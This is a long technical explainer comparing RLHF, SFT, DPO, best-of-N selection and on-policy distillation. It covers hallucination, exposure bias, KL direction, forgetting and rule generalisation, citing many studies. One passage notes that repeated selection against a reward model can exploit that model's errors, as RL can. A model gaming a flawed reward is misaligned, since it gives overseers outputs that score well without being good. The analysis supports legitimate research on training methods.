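Reward models trained on comparisons don't automatically produce suitable scores. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other. If labellers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 90% of the time, both gaps are 2.2 points and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. For a 75% threshold, the second gap must be three times the first, as it would be with preference rates of 73% and 95%. If labellers usually prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know", then answering always has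 a higher expected score than "I don't know". Schulman similarly acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model predicted which answer people would prefer but didn't effectively indicate how much better it was.

Another objection, raised in BlueDot Impact's *Can AI call its own bluffs*, is that a reward model usually starts from the same base model as the policy, so it is unlikely to know more facts and may respond to an answer's tone instead. A reward model can still discourage guessing without knowing the right answer, but only if the labellers check the facts. Suppose it has learned only that answers to a certain kind of question are right 40% of the time. With the 90% figures above, labellers would prefer such an answer over "I don't know" in 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% of cases, so an accurate reward model would give "I don't know" a slightly higher score.

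Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer the model never gives. Goldberg therefore suggests using some SFT first to teach the model to say "I don't know", and warns that the model may then say so too often. The KL penalty also makes this behavior harder to learn, because it penalizes a change from guessing to admitting doubt as much as any other change of the same size.

### Tests of the claim about invention

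*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the claim with closed-book questions, which a model has to answer without consulting a text, and varied the share of SFT examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. This supports Schulman's argument, but also suggests that stopping SFT early would avoid much of the harm. The InstructGPT SFT models made 16 passes through their demonstrations, which may have been enough for the harm to appear.

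Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models' invented answers tend to resemble the responses to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. A model trained on confident responses to those examples answers unfamiliar questions confidently, while one trained to respond "I don't know" tends to do that instead. The pattern held in controlled experiments with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward models.

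This finding supports Schulman's account of the cause but weakens the case that only reinforcement learning can fix it. A developer can ask the model each training question several times, keep the demonstrated answer if the model is right at least 75% of the time, and otherwise replace it with "I don't know". SFT on this data teaches the same behaviour as the scores of 1, 0 and −3. The model therefore learns when to express doubt, whereas Schulman believed SFT could teach only how. Goldberg's argument, which he writes "provably holds", assumes that nobody knows what the model knows, but a developer can estimate that.

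The estimate requires questions with known answers. Long responses often mix true and false statements, which makes the estimate harder and also makes the responses difficult to score for reinforcement learning. A developer can also leave facts that are unfamiliar to the model out of the demonstrations. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes earlier research in which SFT on facts the model probably knew gave better test accuracy than SFT on all the data.

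Hallucinations after SFT may also come from overusing a newly learned fact rather than from a general habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the words of its answer, even in irrelevant contexts. A model that has just learned about "Solo" might then give that title when asked about other films.

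### Why a reward model should make no difference

Information theory makes it puzzling that RLHF uses a reward model. The reward model learns people's preferences from their comparisons, so it can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. The policy's new answers don't add any either, because the reward model scores them, not a person. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, therefore seems just as good. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, both approaches produce the same model.

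The proof uses the fact that any policy can also serve as a reward model, with the log-probability of an answer as its score:

$$r_\pi(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Direct training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities best predict people's choices. RLHF first finds the reward function $\hat r$ that best predicts the same choices. If the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy's log-probabilities, both minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.

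RLHF then trains a policy to maximise $\hat r$ plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The best such policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x, y)}$. Since $e^{\log \hat\pi} = \hat\pi$, this is the policy that direct training had already found. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and people choose the first 73% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher, and the policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives that answer 73% of the time, as does the policy trained directly on the comparisons.

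This first theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum and leaves out the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. A second theorem includes the penalty and shows that RLHF and DPO agree if the policy can represent the ideal solution. Both theorems compare two ways of using the same preference data, so they do not show that RLHF is equivalent to SFT on demonstrations, which are a different kind of data.

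### Checking may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. To make the comparison fair, they used DPO for both the offline and online versions. They trained the offline version on the original human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

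The online version performed better, although the theory predicts that the two would perform equally well. Its lead in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers changed the number of human comparisons. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human data.

Several explanations did not fit the results well. The online and offline versions took the same number of training steps and used the same kind of penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding prompts to nearly triple the online training data hardly helped, so extra samples did not seem to make optimisation easier. Online training also improved the offline DPO model even when all the comparisons were between summaries from one SFT model, so the reward model did not need unusually varied data.

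Reward models still predicted held-out preferences better than policies that used log-probabilities as scores, although both had learned from the same comparisons and started from the same SFT model. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generation–verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, for example, a reward model only needs to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point.

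In language, a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists. The value of adding token $a$ to a partial answer $s$ is

$$Q(s, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s, a} e^{r(x, y)},$$

which depends on every possible way of finishing the answer. Even a simple reward function $r$ can make $Q$ complicated. DPO has to learn $Q$ from the comparisons, while a reward model has to learn only $r$. If neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions, a limited set of comparisons will teach $r$ more accurately. Reinforcement learning then works out a policy from $r$, so it considers only policies that are optimal for a fairly simple reward function. The detour through a reward model adds no information, but it makes better use of limited data.

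Swamy and colleagues tested this by trying to remove the gap. When they limited summaries to two words, which leaves little for a policy to plan, online training raised the win rate by only about 1 point. They also replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Checking a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and a model that knew the reference could copy it. Online training brought no improvement with this score.

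Both results fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement with any method. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, because the exact words of a reference summary are hard to guess.

In another test, reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Judging may be less simple for harder tasks, since Hou and colleagues got larger gains in mathematics, programming and science with a 32B reward model than with a 9B one. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. They expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning.

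### How far a reward model can be trusted

Even a simple reward function helps only if the reward model's scores stay accurate as the policy changes. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 theory by assuming that training uses the true reward. They prove that after $T$ steps of gradient ascent on $n$ prompts, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$, so under their assumptions longer training doesn't make the policy generalise worse. They tested the result in simulations with 24 and 32 features, but not with language models.

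*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* allows for a learned reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the kind of answers it was trained on, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its average error on the new policy's answers is then at most $\kappa\varepsilon$. For a single prompt, if the training answers came from the SFT model $\pi_0$,

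$$\kappa = \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}}.$$

In the earlier example with three answers, RLHF moved the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so $\kappa$ is about 1.3. A typical error of 0.10 could therefore become an average error of up to 0.13. If the policy always gave the third answer, $\kappa$ would be 2.2 and the limit would rise to 0.22.

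The full bound adds an error from training on a limited number of prompts and answers, and another from capping extreme values in the estimated KL penalty. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't remove the error from having too few prompts. The bound also requires that every answer the policy might give could have appeared in the reward model's training data. If the policy starts to produce answers that the SFT model never would, $\kappa$ becomes infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

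## Does the benefit come from training on the model's own answers?

During SFT, the model learns to continue text written by demonstrators, but when it answers a user, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it starts a sentence that no demonstrator would write, it has no training example of how to continue. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. RLHF avoids it because the model trains on answers it has sampled itself. If this explains why RLHF does better, human preferences may matter less than training the model on its own answers.

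A small risk at each token adds up over a long answer. Suppose that at each token the model has a 0.1% chance of leaving the kind of text it saw in the demonstrations. The probability that it does so at least once in a 500-token answer is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. For a 2,000-token answer, the probability is about 86%. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every token. It doesn't measure how much harm a departure does, which depends on whether the model can recover.

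### How fast mistakes can build up

In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first wrong token, and every later token is wrong too. With a 0.1% risk of error per token, a 500-token answer then has about 107 wrong tokens on average, compared with 0.5 if the model recovers at once. A 1,000-token answer has 368, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong tokens.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general bound. If an imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations an expert gets into, its total loss over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and on some tasks the gap does grow that fast. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached, trains the learner on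 all the data so far, and repeats. The gap is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can repair mistakes quickly, $u$ is small and the gap grows only in proportion to $T$, but if mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the corrections don't improve the bound.

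RLHF gives the learner less information than DAgger does. A reward model scores the finished answer but doesn't show what the language model should have written after a mistake, so DAgger's better bound doesn't automatically apply.

The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic about SFT. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the imitator's shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is at most proportional to

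$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Length doesn't appear in the formula. If each answer gets one overall score between 0 and 1, long answers need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ grows with length and so does the shortfall, but only linearly.

The proof assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It also assumes that the expert always gives the same response to a prompt, but human writers word the same answer in many ways. For such experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step earns a reward. But Foster and colleagues also prove that, even in that case, an expert who corrects the learner as it goes can't improve on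 SFT in general. Exposure bias may therefore be a problem for SFT, but these results don't show that it must be.

### Do language models recover?

Early experiments gave conflicting results. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue either real articles or its own text. On a standard measure of overlap with real text, the two kinds of continuation scored within 0.3% of each other, and the difference didn't grow as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of the real text, the model often went back to writing reasonable sentences.

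In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found that errors grew almost in proportion to the square of the text's length in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They had it write up to 512 tokens and measured its error against a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The accumulation of errors added 39% to the total error when the model sampled tokens normally, and 61% when it always chose the most likely token. Their longer texts may explain why they found a problem that He and colleagues did not.

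Newer models still show the effect on some tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the conversation contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

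Models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer, known as "thinking", were not affected by earlier errors. Qwen3 models can work with thinking switched on or off, so the same trained model can be affected by its earlier errors in one mode and not in the other. Training on the model's own answers is therefore only one possible remedy. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models kept an accurate written count when each turn only required adding 1.

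### Forward and reverse KL divergence

SFT and RLHF also minimise the KL divergence between the model and its target in opposite directions. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $p$ is the distribution of answers the demonstrators write. RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the RLHF optimum derived earlier. The forward divergence averages over the target's answers, so it heavily penalises a model that rarely gives an answer the target often gives. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own answers and penalises those that are rare in the target.

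Suppose a prompt asks for a letter of complaint. A formal letter is good and so is a friendly one, but a letter that switches style halfway is bad. The target has two peaks, with 49.9% formal letters, 49.9% friendly ones and 0.2% mixed. The model can't match this exactly, and training has to settle on one of two approximations:

| Approximation | Formal | Mixed | Friendly | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
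|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| One peak | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out model, which covers both good styles but writes a bad letter a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the model that almost always writes a formal letter. The second result fits the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured after RLHF. If the model could match the target exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

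On-policy training mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can raise the probability of text the model would almost never have written.

Reverse KL lets a model abandon a whole peak of its target, but whether it causes more forgetting than forward KL can depend on how many peaks the model starts with. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Retaining by Doing* with a simulation whose target had one peak for old knowledge and one for a new task. A model with a single peak had to move it, and by the time it had learned the new task it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. A model that started with two peaks could keep one in place and move the other, and it lost almost nothing under reverse KL but 0.12 under forward KL. Real language models have many kinds of behaviour, so the second case is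 probably closer to practice. Reverse KL still caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the model already did.

### "RL's Razor"

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because, among the possible solutions to a new task, it tends to find one close to the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Their reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards rather than human feedback, and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used worked answers from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics.

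A single training run could give a misleading comparison, because a higher learning rate can improve the new skill while damaging old ones. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. They measured old abilities with six standard tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Scores on these tests hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell substantially with SFT, most of all after training on mathematics. SFT gave much the same trade-off in models with 3B, 7B and 14B parameters.

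The three-answer example from earlier shows how reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting model without a penalty. The starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose now that A is wrong while B and C are both right. Removing A and scaling up the others gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4, at a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. No other model that is always right is closer. SFT on demonstrations that all give C leads to 0, 0 and 1, which is also always right but has a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that neural networks don't strictly meet, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest model that is always right.

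They also claim that distance predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, measured on prompts from the new task. To test this with little compute, they trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. Distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, distance explained 71%.

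In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the answers the model learned to give, and SFT could get the same advantage with the right demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model and makes wrong answers less likely. A further test on the chemistry questions separated the effects of these two features. A method that sampled from the current model but learned only from correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This suggests that sampling from the current model, rather than negative feedback, prevents the forgetting.

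Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, again with verifiable rewards. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each cell below gives the gain on the training task and then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points:

| Training task | SFT on a 70B model's answers | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
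| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

SFT also made the model worse at conversation. Before training, the model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. It won none after SFT on arithmetic puzzles and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

But Chen and colleagues dispute the claim that distance determines forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52. When they trained a 1B Llama model on general knowledge, one kind of SFT moved it less than another (a divergence of 39 compared with 48) but caused more forgetting (35 points compared with 29).

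Both studies trained models on one narrow task at a time, and a model can keep its old abilities but still do poorly on new kinds of input. InstructGPT's alignment tax shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback can damage old abilities. A reward model with systematic errors may push a policy away from its old behaviour in ways that a reward based on checking the final answer does not.

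### Changes inside the model

Reinforcement learning also changed models' internal representations less than SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the specific changes responsible in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained base models on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or SFT on solutions from a 32B model. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78% before training, 76% after reinforcement learning and 30% after SFT. On a set of science questions, the corresponding scores were 87%, 91% and 79%.

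They then used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that represents the internal activity of several models with one shared set of features. Each feature is a pattern of activity that may correspond to a concept or a step in the model's processing. SFT created many features that the base model lacked, and most of the prominent ones appeared early in training and stayed. Reinforcement learning created fewer new features, and the prominent ones kept changing until late in the run.

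To find features that helped with other subjects, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. On these questions, 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B were more active in the reinforcement-learning model in all five non-mathematical tests. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learning models get 14% to 46% of the selected questions wrong. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

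This is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than it seems. The selected questions were all ones that the reinforcement-learning models had answered correctly and the base models had answered wrongly. Any change to the models could therefore only lower the reinforcement-learning models' scores and raise the base models' scores. On four-option questions, a base model would get about 25% right if the change merely made it guess at random, which is more than some of the reported gains. Strengthening an equal number of randomly chosen features would be a fairer baseline.

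The comparison of training methods has a similar weakness. Both methods used the same problems, but only the SFT model was trained to copy another model's long solutions, and its learning rate was 50 times higher. Either difference could have produced many of the new features.

### DPO learns from preferences without sampling

If training on the model's own answers is what matters, then methods that learn from fixed preference data should do worse. DPO is the best-known such method, and Meta used it for its Llama 3 models. Its loss comes from solving the formula for the RLHF optimum for the reward:

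$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel. What remains can train the policy directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

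The DPO loss starts at 0.69, when the policy is identical to the SFT model. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22. It also falls to 0.22 if the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to an eighth of its starting value. In the second case, the lost probability moves to answers nobody has compared, which may be worse than either. On-policy training would sample and score these answers, but DPO on fixed data does not.

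Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In the replication by Karouzos and colleagues, Llama models trained with PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries did about equally well on news. But Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO clearly beat offline DPO. Their experiment better isolates the effect of fresh answers, because both methods used the same loss and the same human comparisons.

Online training also needs a way to score the new answers. A DPO policy can score them itself, since $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ acts as an implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this implicit reward with separately trained reward models, at 2B and 7B parameters. On familiar data, the two were about equally accurate at picking the answer that judges preferred. On unfamiliar data, the separate reward model was more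 accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

The difference affected the trained policies. After DPO on fixed data, a 2B model won 10.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4. After two more rounds, in which the model answered new prompts and trained on the results, its win rate rose to 11.1% when the implicit reward scored the answers and to 13.9% when the separate reward model did. Both versions trained on the model's own answers, so most of the improvement depended on using the separate reward model. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that fresh answers help most when the reward model is reliable.

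### Supervised training on selected answers

A developer can also train on a model's own answers without reinforcement learning, by sampling several, keeping the best and running SFT on those. One round of this often does little. In AlpacaFarm, further SFT on the answers that people preferred didn't improve the model. Chen and colleagues used verifiable rewards to select the starting model's correct answers and ran one round of SFT on them, but the model still forgot a lot.

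That result is surprising given "RL's Razor". Of all the distributions that are always right, the model's own correct answers, in their original proportions, are the closest to the model, so SFT on them should barely change it. The model may have changed more because it went through a fixed sample twice and learned the wording of those particular answers. When Chen and colleagues instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, accuracy matched or exceeded that of SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

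Repeating the process also lets selection go much further. In the three-answer example, best-of-2 sampling chooses answer C 36% of the time. If SFT reproduces that distribution exactly and the developer repeats the step, C's share rises to 59%, the same as with best-of-4. In general, $k$ rounds of best-of-N have the same effect as one round of best-of-$N^k$. Best-of-N produces a KL divergence of about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so six rounds of best-of-16 would reach about 15.6 with only 96 samples per prompt. That is within the 14 to 18 range that Stiennon and colleagues measured for PPO. Repeated SFT can therefore, in principle, move a model as far as reinforcement learning does, and it can exploit a reward model's errors just as badly.

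### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation lies between SFT and reinforcement learning. A smaller "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model computes what it would have written at each point. Training then reduces

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big),$$

where the student wrote the tokens $y$. It resembles DAgger with a language model as the expert. If the student makes a false start, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there, which a demonstration can't do.

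| Method | Who writes the training answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | The next token of the demonstration |
| DPO on fixed data | Usually models, before training | Which of two answers is better |
| Repeated SFT on selected answers | The model itself, renewed each round | Keep or discard |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probabilities at every token |
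| RLHF | The model itself | A score for the whole answer |

A 500-token answer gives the student 500 pieces of feedback instead of one score, and nobody has to compare answers or train a reward model. But the student needs a teacher that is already good at the task, and the method pulls it towards the teacher's behaviour, including its faults. As with DAgger, the teacher's feedback is useful only if the teacher can continue sensibly from the student's mistakes, which look unlike anything the teacher would have written.

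On-policy distillation could also help show whether RLHF's benefit comes from training on the model's own answers. If a student model learned more from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers than from copying the same teacher's answers, the difference would show how much training on its own answers helps when no human preferences are involved.

Copying can still work well when the teacher is close to the student. Shenfeld and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on answers from a model they had trained with reinforcement learning, and the new model matched the first one's balance between new skill and old abilities. Chen and colleagues did the same with answers collected during a reinforcement-learning run, and got slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than with reinforcement learning itself. With verifiable rewards, reinforcement learning was useful mainly for finding suitable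 answers, and SFT could teach them almost as well.

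## Can SFT catch up if it is given better data?

When SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning, the cause may be the training method or the demonstrations. Researchers have debated which since 2025, mostly using experiments with verifiable rewards rather than human feedback, so only some of the lessons apply to RLHF.

### A card game and a walk through New York

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions along streets in New York. It turns by compass direction ("northeast") in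 training and by relative direction ("slightly left") in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the training rule the king is worth 10, so (3 × 10 − 6) × 1 = 24 is correct. Under the test rule it is worth 13, so that formula is wrong and (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24 is correct. A model that ignores the sentence about face cards can do well in training and still fail the test.

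The researchers first trained the model with some SFT. They then trained it further with either more SFT or PPO and a verifiable reward, using equal compute. The table shows success rates under the changed rules, measured per hand for cards and per move for navigation.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
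| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the difference comes from SFT making the model worse, since reinforcement learning added only 3 to 11 points. In the card game, the gain from reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model try each hand several times. The model got a message after each failure, and one success was enough. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

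Reinforcement learning had a larger advantage when the rules stayed the same and the scenery changed. The starting model completed three of 18 routes in nine cities. Reinforcement learning raised that to 14, and more SFT lowered it to two.

Chu and colleagues tested richer demonstrations by adding failed attempts and feedback to the SFT prompts. They saw the same decline and attributed it to "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". But the face cards still had one fixed value in those demonstrations, so the model could still learn to produce the right answers without using the rule. Reinforcement learning also failed completely on a model that had been through no SFT, because the answers were too rambling to score, and it couldn't restore the performance of a model that had been through far too much SFT.

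### Transfer from mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied a more practical kind of transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone and testing it on other subjects. For SFT they used correct worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and for reinforcement learning they rewarded correct final answers. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

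| Kind of test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, programming, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, common sense, instructions, false claims) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores beside it average 51.0.)

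SFT did transfer to other reasoning tasks, where it gained 15 points over the base model. It failed on the tasks that need little reasoning. Some of that failure may come from the format of its answers rather than lost ability. HaluEval, one of the four tests in the last row, consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it rarely gave an answer the scoring program could read.

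Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. They measured transfer by dividing a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics, so a model that gains little in mathematics can get a misleadingly high index. An SFT model that they trained on shorter solutions gained little in mathematics and got an index of 742 for other reasoning. The reinforcement-learning model got 80, even though it scored higher on those reasoning tests.

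### What carries over to human feedback

Unlike a verifiable reward, a reward model can become inaccurate as the policy changes, so these experiments can overstate what RLHF would achieve on unfamiliar inputs. The benefits of sampling from the current model carry over better to RLHF, which also samples from it.

The findings about SFT depend on the tasks but not on the reward. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations repeated one instruction thousands of times. An assistant's demonstrations usually cover many different requests, so its developer is less likely to run into this problem. The lesson about fair comparisons still applies to RLHF, since InstructGPT's SFT and RLHF models also learned from unmatched data.

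### Varied rules and written reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the failure using Chu and colleagues' card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their Sokoban demonstrations used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", which they renamed in the tests, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. After ordinary SFT, both models scored zero with the new names.

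The researchers then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. The success rate jumped to 90% or more. The models could still solve the puzzles but were using the commands they had learned. SFT had taught them to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

Varying that part solved the problem. Lin, Sang and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in every training example and stated their meanings in the prompt, which raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning before the answer. Each cell gives the Qwen result and then the Llama result:

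| Training | Face cards worth 10 | All worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers alone | 61% / 71% | 23% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| SFT with varied rules | 78% / 82% | 71% / 64% | 7% / 6% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 95% / 96% | 90% / 91% | 86% / 86% |
| SFT with both | 96% / 97% | 93% / 93% | 89% / 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% / 92% | 80% / 87% | 80% / 76% |

Training on varied rules worked when the new values were small, but it barely helped with the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule also introduces harder arithmetic, with numbers above 10 that never appear in training. Written reasoning made the difference on that rule, since it lets a model try combinations and check them instead of having to find the formula without any visible working.

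The comparison has weaknesses that favour SFT. Lin, Sang and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its average score across all the tests, including the unfamiliar ones. A developer couldn't do this for inputs that nobody has seen yet. The choice matters most for ordinary SFT, whose scores under new rules often rose briefly and then collapsed. Their reinforcement learning also seems to have gone badly in one case. The Llama model trained that way solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles, compared with about 92% after SFT on answers alone.

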